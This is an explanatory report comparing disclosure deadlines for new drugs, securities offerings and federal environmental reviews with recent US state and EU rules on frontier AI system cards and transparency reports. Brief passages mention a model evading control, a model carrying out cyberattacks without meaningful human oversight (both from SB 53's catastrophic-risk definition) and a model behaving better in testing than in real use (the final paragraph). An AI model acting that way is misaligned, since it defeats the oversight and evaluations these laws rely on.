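# Disclosure timing rules in drug approval, securities offerings and environmental review as precedents for frontier AI

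## What are disclosure timing rules, and how do the three regimes differ?

A disclosure timing rule sets a legal deadline for someone to reveal what they know about the risks of a product, an investment or a project. United States law has three long-standing sets of such rules. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its evidence before it sells a new drug. A company that sells shares or bonds to the public must make the facts available to buyers by the time of the sale. A federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before it commits to it. Lawmakers now face the same question of timing for frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. These are very capable general-purpose AI models trained with very large computing power, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.

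A rule can require disclosure before a decision, at the moment of sale, or afterwards. Disclosure before the decision can still change it, but everyone has to wait for the tests, and nobody yet has experience of the product in wide use. Disclosure at the moment of sale lets the seller proceed without an official's approval and gives the buyer a choice, often with little time to make it. Disclosure afterwards draws on real experience and delays nothing, but it comes too late for the first people harmed. Most regimes combine these timings. Drug makers, for instance, must show that a drug is safe and effective before sale and then report injuries that turn up later.

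### Drugs: the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act

The drug rule began with a poisoning in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent 633 shipments across the country. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats; *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* puts the count at 105.

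The FDA could seize the stock only by charging misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no case.

By then, a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it, according to *Part II* of the FDA's own history, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938. The act required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

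Under the 1938 rule, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it filed unless the FDA objected, which lawyers would call clearance by lapse of time. One drug submitted under this rule was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad prescribed widely for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, found the company's safety data incomplete and refused to clear it, although Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. In 1961, reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary article by Clarke, credits the episode with reviving a stalled reform bill, which became the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. The amendments required proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe, and they ended automatic clearance. Since then, a company has needed approval,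 a positive decision by the regulator, before it may sell a new drug.

Margaret Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, described the agency before 1962 as a "helpless bystander" in an article that the FDA published for the same anniversary. This overstates the agency's weakness, since Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the old rule. After the amendments, a drug stayed off the market if an overworked or timid reviewer did nothing, whereas the same inaction had previously let it on.

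### Securities: the Securities Act of 1933

The securities rule responded to a different complaint, that sellers hid facts they knew. Less than a month after taking office, Roosevelt (1933) said in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities* that the public had lost heavily through dishonest selling. He asked for "full publicity and information" with every new issue, and wanted to add "let the seller also beware" to the old rule that the buyer must beware. Prosecutors at the time had to work as indirectly as the FDA did with the elixir. According to Time's *National Affairs*, the charge available against a crooked stock promoter was mail fraud.

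Congress passed the Securities Act on May 27, 1933. The SEC Historical Society's *1930's New Foundations* calls it the first general federal law on issuing securities. The Federal Trade Commission administered it until Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934.

Under the Act, the issuer (the company or other body selling the security) files a registration statement that describes its business, its management and the security, and includes audited accounts. The prospectus is the part of that statement that goes to buyers. The Act's core provision, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*, bars the issuer from offering the security before filing, selling it before the registration statement takes effect, or delivering it unless a prospectus accompanies or precedes it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed giving issuers more freedom over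 the timing of their offerings, though adoption remained uncertain, according to The National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026).

### Federal projects: the National Environmental Policy Act

The sponsors of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) were responding to a general problem rather than a single disaster. They complained that federal agencies built and licensed projects without considering the effects on land, air and water, because the agencies' governing laws gave them no mandate to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* traces the remedy to a Senate hearing in April 1969. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, urged that the new policy have an "action-forcing" part and proposed that agencies include an evaluation of environmental effects in their own proposals. Senator Henry Jackson, who sponsored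 the bill, agreed that without such a procedure the policy would remain a lofty declaration.

Jackson's amended bill asked the responsible official for a "finding" that someone had studied the environmental impact. The conference committee, which reconciled the House and Senate versions, replaced "finding" with "detailed statement". This mattered because an official can make a finding in one sentence, but outsiders can check a detailed statement against the facts and challenge it in court. President Nixon signed the Act on January 1, 1970.

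The detailed statement became known as the environmental impact statement (EIS), which a federal agency must complete before a major action that significantly affects the environment. It must cover the expected effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, and the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity. It must also list what the Act calls "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". The aim was to give officials this information while they could still choose differently.

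### Five questions for comparing timing rules

Five questions reveal differences among the three statutes beyond their dates and subjects. The same questions apply equally well to a rule for AI models.

1. What event triggers the duty? A rule that applies at the point of sale misses whatever happens earlier. Clarke mentions that before 1962 drug makers routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try them out on patients.
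2. Who receives the information? It may go to a regulator, a customer, the general public, or the very official who is about to decide.
3. What can the recipient do with it? Some recipients can forbid the step. Others can only decline to take part, or complain.
4. How long does the recipient have? A long report that arrives an hour before the decision is of little use to anyone.
5. Can anyone undo the step? If so, late disclosure costs less, because a correction can still follow.

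| Question | New drugs | Securities offerings | Federal projects (NEPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What event triggers the duty? | Putting a new drug into interstate commerce | Offering, selling and delivering a security, with a condition for each | An agency's proposal for a major action that significantly affects the environment |
| Who receives the information? | The FDA receives the full evidence; doctors and patients get the labeling | The SEC, the public shortly after filing, and each buyer through the prospectus | The deciding official, other agencies and the public |
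| What can the recipient do with it? | The FDA can approve or refuse | Buyers can walk away, or sue later if the disclosure was false or incomplete; the SEC can block sales over faulty disclosure | The official must consider it but may proceed; outsiders can comment, and can sue over the procedure |
| How long does the recipient have? | 180 days by statute, or longer if the applicant agrees | No minimum reading time in the core provision; the prospectus may arrive with the security | No fixed period in the 1970 text; amendments of 2023 set deadlines for the agency's documents |
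| Can anyone undo the step? | Sales can stop, but nobody can take back a dose | Largely, because a court can order the seller to pay money | Often not, once construction has changed the site |

The 180-day entry for drugs is the government's deadline, under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, to either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing on whether it is approvable. If the FDA misses the deadline, the applicant still has no approval and cannot sell the drug.

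### Who judges after the disclosure

Under drug law, a regulator must approve a drug after the company discloses its information and before the drug goes on sale. Even a fully informed patient whose doctor agrees cannot simply buy an unapproved drug on the market. The elixir shows why Congress did not rely only on disclosure to customers. One Mississippi doctor, A.S. Calhoun, lost six patients to a medicine he had prescribed in good faith, from a company he regarded as reputable. A leaflet could not have warned him, because the company had not investigated the danger. Ballentine points out that a few simple animal tests, or a reading of the medical journals, would have revealed it. Requiring approval forces someone to produce that knowledge, while requiring companies to publish what they already know does not. The drawback is that patients who could have benefited from a good drug must go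 without it during the months of review.

Congress refused to give the SEC any such role. Roosevelt's message said that the government should do nothing that could be read as guaranteeing a security's soundness, and his *Statement on Signing the Securities Bill* described the Act as "no insurance against errors of judgment." Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2020) section, effectiveness does not mean that the Commission has found the registration statement accurate or approved the security, and a seller who tells a buyer otherwise commits an offense. An issuer may therefore sell a terrible investment if it describes the investment truthfully. The SEC's guide leaves judging the investment to "investors, not the government", and notes that buyers can recover losses if they prove that important information was missing or wrong.

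NEPA requires an agency to consider the environmental effects of a proposed action but leaves the decision to the agency. In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not require agencies to favor the environment in their decisions. NEPA allows an agency to destroy a wetland after honestly describing the destruction, though other laws may prevent it. Unlike in the other two regimes, the same body discloses and decides. No agency has the power to enforce NEPA's review requirements.

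Private lawsuits fill that gap. According to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, agencies were still losing such cases frequently after 45 years of NEPA, and courts then halted the project until the agency had followed the procedure. That record is a poor guide to an agency's chances in court today. The value of these lawsuits is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics say opponents use NEPA to stall projects they dislike, while others reply that litigation arises only when agencies skip steps.

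### What carries over to an AI model

Frontier developers already publish system cards, either voluntarily or to satisfy a legal duty. A system card is a safety document about a model that typically describes how the developer tested it and what risks the developer found. In form, it is closest to a prospectus, because the developer writes it, anyone can read it, and publishing it does not amount to official permission.

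The comparison with securities law is weaker when the people harmed are not the buyers. Securities law can leave the judgement to buyers because their own money is at stake. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the victims never chose the product and had no reason to read its system card. Their position is more like that of someone who lives downstream of a federal dam. On the other hand, much of the relevant knowledge does not exist until someone tests the model, as with the elixir, which makes the case more like drug law.

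Some AI releases can be reversed and others cannot. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and gives customers access over the internet can restrict it or switch it off when a problem appears, although any harm already done remains. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and cannot take them back. In 1937 the FDA assigned nearly its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to tracking down Elixir Sulfanilamide. They checked order slips one at a time and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons; the gallons they missed had caused the deaths. There is no fixed quantity of a downloaded model to recover, because anyone with a copy can make more.

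## When must frontier AI developers disclose safety information now?

Frontier developers must generally disclose safety information by the time they release a model. California has required this since January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted a requirement in almost the same words, and the European Union sets a similar deadline for a much longer document that goes to a regulator. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

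### California: before or at release

California's *SB 53*, signed on September 29, 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report covers the model's uses, limits and, for the largest companies, assessed risks. A system card that contains the same information also meets the requirement.

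When a developer must disclose depends largely on what counts as "deploying" a model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Use by the developer's own staff does not count, nor does giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

Selling access over the internet is therefore deployment. An open-weight release is too, since anyone who downloads the parameters can copy and modify them. The same deadline applies to both, although a developer can later withdraw only the online access.

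A limited launch to a few paying customers also seems to count, because those customers are third parties using the model. If so, the report is due when the first customers get access, and opening the model to everyone else a month later would require no new report unless the developer had substantially changed it. Early-access programs, in which a developer may give selected companies a model weeks before launch and ask for their comments, are harder to classify. If the main purpose is evaluation, no report is due yet, but if the companies are already running their business on the model, one probably is. The developer initially makes that judgement.

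The developer also helps decide what counts as a substantial modification. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so two companies could make similar changes and reach different answers. Outsiders can at least read the criterion and complain if the company ignores it.

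How much the report must contain depends on the company's revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that every frontier developer has to publish one. The basic version gives the developer's website and a way to get in touch, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but it does not include a risk assessment.

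Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also describe how far outside evaluators took part and what else they did to follow their frameworks. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A young company with little revenue could therefore raise enough money to train and release a very capable model without publishing anything about these dangers.

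SB 53 requires large developers to write their own frameworks and comply with them, but it does not list the tests they must finish before release. If a developer's framework commits it to running a particular biological-weapons test before every launch, skipping the test violates the law, whereas a vaguer commitment creates a vaguer duty.

The framework has a separate publication deadline. After materially changing its framework, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore loosen a risk threshold, release a model under the looser threshold, and publish the new framework some weeks later. The report issued at launch would still have to summarize the assessments honestly, but readers might not yet have the current standard to compare them with.

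### What "concurrently" allows

A developer can meet the deadline by publishing its transparency report at the moment it launches the model, for example by linking to the system card in the launch announcement. Nobody outside the company can then read the card before the company decides to launch. Some system cards run to more than a hundred pages, so many customers will be using the model well before any independent expert has finished reading.

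The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the same phrase in New York's law as "before or at the time of" deployment. An analysis of SB 53 prepared for the California Legislature omits "concurrently" and describes a stricter duty to publish "before deploying", but the enacted text binds developers.

Adding the word "before" would not by itself guarantee readers time with the card before release, because a developer could comply by posting it one minute early. The law would also have to set a minimum number of days, and none of the three state laws does.

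It is also unclear how long after a model's release a card can appear and still count as published "concurrently." SB 53 neither defines the word nor allows a grace period, and companies often release a model in stages over a day or more. A card that appears an hour after the announcement is arguably concurrent, but that would be hard to argue for one that appears three weeks later.

Proving that a card was late can be hard. SB 53 requires the transparency report to include the model's release date, but not the date the report was published. It also does not require developers to keep a public record of changes to a card after launch. A critic who suspects that a company posted a card late, or added a section afterwards, needs an archived copy of the page.

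A deadline at release still affects what developers do before release. They have to write the report while the model is in testing, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask what the tests found before the launch. Publishing at release also lets a company keep its product plans secret and doesn't delay the launch. But outsiders can influence only what happens after release. They can press for tighter safeguards or a withdrawal, which is of little use once the model's weights are public.

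### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, sets the same rule as California's law. The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The replacement, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's phrase "before, or concurrently with" and its definition of "deploy" word for word, and requires the same two-level transparency report.

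New York adds a duty that starts earlier. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Because the duty covers development, it can apply long before there is a model to release. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about what a model can do. The developer renews it every two years or when the information materially changes. Developers still disclose findings about a particular model at release.

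The office may also write regulations, and the Act allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask for a copy of each transparency report some days before release. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, because the legislature set the publication deadline at release and an agency cannot rewrite the statute.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), on July 6, 2026. The act repeats California's sentence on timing, with small changes around it. Its exception for outside testers also covers giving a model to a third party for research. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make releases easier to compare.

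Lawyers could disagree about when Illinois transparency reports become compulsory. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the Act's effective date as January 1, 2027, with many of the substantive obligations beginning in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to place the transparency reports in the 2028 group. However, the statute attaches the 2028 date to the framework and a new annual audit. Read literally, the subsection on transparency reports applies from the day the Act takes effect, because it has no start date of its own. But a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under its framework, which Illinois does not require until a year later. In practice, the dispute may matter little to a company that already publishes the same report to comply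 with California law.

The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit, starting in 2028, in which an independent third party checks whether a large developer has complied with the framework and reporting duties. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents, and so can compare a system card with what the developer withheld. But developers can release models without waiting for the audit, so a model released the day after one could be on the market for most of a year before an independent auditor checks its report.

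Under all three laws, large developers also send state officials periodic summaries of risks from internal use, and every frontier developer must report serious incidents.

### The European Union: a report to the regulator

The EU's AI Act has a different trigger, which is placing a model on the European market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to public health, safety or society, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

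A provider (the Act's word for the company that offers the model) must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before training, so the Commission may learn of a model well before release, while it is still being trained. The notice does not start a waiting period, and the provider may release the model as soon as its other duties are complete.

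A Code of Practice fills in the details. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Companies that sign gain a presumption of conformity. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

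Under that chapter, which the European Commission (2025) received with the rest of the Code, a developer must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, access to the report "by the time" the model goes on the market. A developer could meet this deadline on launch day, as it could in California.

The Model Report is much more detailed than a state transparency report. In it, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and, subject to confidentiality, any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took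 part, the company must explain why it qualified for an exception.

A company may delay the full report by up to 15 business days, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The rest, including the test results, sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports, can follow later. The regulator could therefore receive the company's reasons for releasing a model three weeks before it sees most of the evidence, while the model is already on sale. The extension applies only to handing over the report, so the company must still complete its risk assessment before release.

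Later changes follow the same pattern. When a company deliberately alters a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment and an updated report before putting the altered version on the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days after signing it off internally, which may be after the launch. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed, a record that SB 53 does not require. For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will soon be replaced by the company, or is no riskier than a comparable safe model.

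The public is in a weaker position. Under the Code, companies publish a summarized version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to an existing one or safer. This requirement does not tie publication to the release date. Europeans who want to read about a model's risks on launch day may therefore have to rely on the report that California requires.

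The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers from that date include demanding information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. Recall is the closest equivalent in any of these regimes to the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market, although it applies only after a model is released.

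### Who receives the information

| Law | In force | What the public gets | What a regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Transparency report by release, with risk summaries from large developers | Incident reports and internal-use summaries; no separate filing of the transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same types of report as California, plus a statement of identity and ownership before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a model |
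| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California, with machine-readable risk summaries, and later an annual audit summary and redacted audit report | Same types of report as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | A summary where necessary, with no date tied to release | Notice within two weeks of the computing threshold, then the Model Report by market placement or up to 15 business days later |

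The state laws direct disclosure mainly to the public, while the European Code directs it mainly to the regulator. In California, anyone can read the transparency report on launch day, but no official has a duty to read it. In Europe, the AI Office receives a much fuller document, the Model Report, and the public may see only a summary. The state laws also let a developer redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state at release. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

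Journalists, academics and rival companies read system cards closely but cannot make developers disclose what the cards leave out. The AI Office can ask for more information, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether it has.

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Before these duties began, developers chose whether and when to publish system cards. Four releases from 2025 show how long after the model the card could appear.

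| Release | Available to users | Card published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | No card |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

All four releases came before the EU's rules took effect and before SB 53 existed, so none of them broke the laws described above. They are useful test cases for the current wording.

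OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its most expensive ChatGPT plan. It published the system card when it extended access to cheaper plans. Under SB 53, those first subscribers would be third parties using the model, so the report the law requires would have been due on February 2 if the underlying model crossed the computing threshold and counted as new or substantially modified.

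Google described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and, for that reason, had not yet published a model card. SB 53 has no exception for experimental products. Google could argue that it released the model mainly for evaluation, but that would be difficult because ordinary users could use it for anything in the Gemini app.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, companies would no longer decide for themselves what counts as a frontier model, since the law uses a threshold based on computing power. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model meets it, because developers often keep their computing figures private and the transparency report does not have to include them. When a model appears without a report, the public may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the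 threshold.

Grok 4 is the clearest case. If it was above the threshold, no reasonable reading of "concurrent" would cover a model card published six weeks after launch.

The European extension looks generous beside this record. Deep Research's card arrived 17 business days after launch and Gemini's 16, barely longer than the 15 that the Code can allow. A signatory would have to give the AI Office its reasons for proceeding in the meantime, which is better than silence. But a three-week wait for the public could still be lawful in Europe, even where it would violate SB 53.

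### Proposals for a federal rule

Proposals for a national law include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House, a draft from Senate negotiators, and a draft bill from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. None had become law by early October 2026. A federal statute could override the state deadlines. If Congress kept them, the statute's effect would differ from state to state.

New York's new office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own. Even then, the transparency report would still be due by release.

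Illinois went further by treating a developer that follows a federal law designated by the state's emergency management agency as complying with the whole Illinois Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standards. To qualify, the federal law must have equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and it must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act. None of these conditions specifically requires a report at release. The agency could refuse to designate a federal law without that requirement as not substantially equivalent. If it did designate such a law, developers would have a fair argument that Illinois no longer required a transparency report on launch day.

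## What must be shown before a new drug can be sold?

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the FDA that the drug is safe and works for a stated use, that its factory can make the drug consistently, and that the label is accurate. Drug law sets a standard for this evidence, and the company has to wait while government scientists check it. State AI laws largely let developers choose their own safety tests and publish the results on launch day.

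### From trials to a decision

Most of the evidence comes from trials in people, which a company can begin only after a separate filing with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the usual order, which starts with Phase I trials that test for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease. Phase II and III trials then measure the drug's safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, so its staff already know the drug when the application arrives.

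Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. A company therefore has to compare its drug with a control, often a placebo or an existing treatment, and cannot rely on doctors' testimonials. It normally chooses the main outcome in advance, such as survival after two years, and discusses that choice with the FDA. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report the one that looked good by chance.

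The company then submits a new drug application, which contains the trial results, often with data on each patient, along with animal studies, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, although a small company can ask the FDA to waive it for its first drug.

FDA staff have 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review, without yet judging whether the drug works. If a major part is missing, they can refuse to file the application, and the company must fix and resubmit it. This check stops a company from starting the review clock with an incomplete application. California's law does not provide for a similar check on AI transparency reports.

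The timetable for the full review comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which lets the FDA charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency agrees to performance goals, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within ten months after the 60-day check. The goal is six months for a priority review, which the agency grants to drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The total time from submission is about a year for a standard review and eight months for a priority review. For other drugs, the ten or six months run from submission. These goals matter more in practice than the 180 days in the statute. The FDA has shorter routes for emergencies and some serious diseases.

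The FDA can take difficult questions to an advisory committee, a panel of outside specialists that usually includes someone representing patients or consumers. The members hear from the company, the agency and the public at an open meeting and often vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. In November 2020, none of the 11 voting members accepted the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug seven months later through its accelerated approval pathway.

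Toward the end of the review, the company and the FDA negotiate the label. Legally, the label is a document for doctors that can run to dozens of pages and covers the approved uses, doses, warnings, side effects and trial results. The company proposes the wording in its application and must attach notes that link each statement to the supporting data. FDA reviewers edit the draft line by line and send it back. For example, a company might want approval for everyone with a disease, while the FDA will approve the drug only for patients who have already tried an older one, because the trial enrolled nobody else. They may also disagree about how prominent a warning should be, or whether a minor trial result can appear.

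If the FDA approves the drug, it sends a letter with the final label attached, and the company can start selling. If not, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The company can then run another trial, fix its factory, resubmit or give up.

### Why the label can exist before the first sale

A drug label can describe benefits and side effects before ordinary patients take the drug because the company had to find out about them first. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the label and the experiments it draws on are both required, and that FDA staff examine them together. A drug company that left out its main safety results would not get past the filing check, whereas an AI developer can truthfully write in a system card that it did not test for a particular danger and still release the model.

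Even well-run trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, a company that tests the drug on 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Labels therefore change after approval as reports come in. Even with its known gaps, the approved label gives doctors a tested starting point, which no one had for the elixir in 1937.

### What the public sees, and when

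The FDA receives the evidence long before the public does.

| Stage | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| A trial begins | The company registers most trials after Phase I in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first participant |
| A trial ends | Results are generally due within a year, but the company can delay them while it seeks a first approval |
| The FDA reviews the application | Usually nothing from the FDA, which does not normally confirm that an application exists; the company may announce it |
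| An advisory committee meets | The FDA posts briefing papers, usually two business days before the meeting |
| The FDA approves the drug | The label and approval letter appear first; for a new active ingredient, the agency must publish its scientific reviews within 30 days |
| The FDA rejects the application | Since September 2025, the FDA has said that it will publish rejection letters soon after it sends them |

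Outside experts may have only two business days before an advisory committee meets to read briefing papers that can run to hundreds of pages, though they can still raise objections at the meeting. Most drugs do not go to a committee, and for those, independent scientists see the FDA's reasoning only after the drug can be sold. The reviews published at that point are unusually detailed and can reveal that the agency's own staff disagreed.

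Rejections used to be much harder to study because a company could describe the FDA's objections in its own words or say little about them. In July 2025 the agency published about 200 past rejection letters, mostly for drugs it later approved. It released 89 more in September, including some for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters promptly. The FDA removes trade secrets from the letters, but rival companies can now learn from a failure without repeating it, and investors can compare a company's announcement with the letter itself.

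Trial registration is the easiest of these practices to copy for AI. Because a company registers a trial before it knows the result, outsiders can notice when the result never appears. Frontier developers have no similar duty to list their planned safety tests, so a reader of a system card cannot tell whether the developer ran another test and left it out. A public registry would help, although it might have to keep the details of some tests secret so developers could not train a model to pass them.

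### The proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Calls to model AI regulation on drug approval became prominent in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed creating an agency to license AI development above a certain scale at a Senate hearing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for a regime like the FDA's at a congressional hearing.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made the most detailed proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. They interviewed 20 experts and based their proposal on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the riskiest category, which includes implants such as pacemakers.

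Under this plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and document its data and tests. It would need approval just before making the model widely available. The application would include internal and outside audits, the results of red teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave), and trials with a small group of users. Some high-risk uses, such as in hospitals, would need a second approval. An expert committee with public representatives would advise on uncertain cases.

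Stein and Dunlop accepted that nobody yet knew what score a model should need to pass. They proposed that regulators start with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, learn from developers' evidence, and set fixed thresholds later. Even at the start, the developer would have to make the case for safety. Interviewed by Hendrix in *An FDA for AI?* (2023), Dunlop contrasted this with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had to find the dangers itself, though developers had agreed to give it early access to their models.

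*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the American research group AI Now Institute, put more weight on the evidence that drug approval produces than on the agency itself. It took no position on whether the United States needed a new AI regulator. It drew on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It also argued that a regulator has most power before a product reaches the market, because a company that wants to sell has a strong reason to cooperate. Once the product is on sale, a rich technology company can treat a fine as a business expense.

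The two institutes disagreed about where approval should apply. Stein and Dunlop wanted general-purpose models to need approval, so that a dangerous one would not reach thousands of other products. AI Now thought FDA methods suited finished applications better, because a regulator can test whether a tool for reading X-rays finds tumors but cannot list every harm that a general model might cause. It suggested that financial regulators, who watch for failures that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for general models.

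AI Now's approach is more practical for everyday products, but it would miss some of the dangers that concern lawmakers most. A person who wants help making a biological weapon can ask the general model directly, and no hospital or school regulator would see that use. To cover catastrophic risks, approval has to apply to the model itself, where it is hardest to apply.

### Why drug approval fits AI badly

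Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval based on the results. They think this combination suits medicines because a century of law and science developed around it. Frontier AI lacks much of that legal and scientific support.

Regulators would struggle to define the product if AI models needed approval as drugs do. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. But a company and its customers can alter an AI model after release by training it on new data or connecting it to software that lets it act on its own. Each change might make the model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. If every change did, developers would apply constantly, but if only new models did, a company could get approval for a safe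 version and then change it substantially without another review.

The harms from AI models are also much less certain than those from drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, because researchers have studied it for decades and can estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how likely a model is to help someone cause a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers can only check for dangers they have thought of. A model might also behave better in testing than it does in use.

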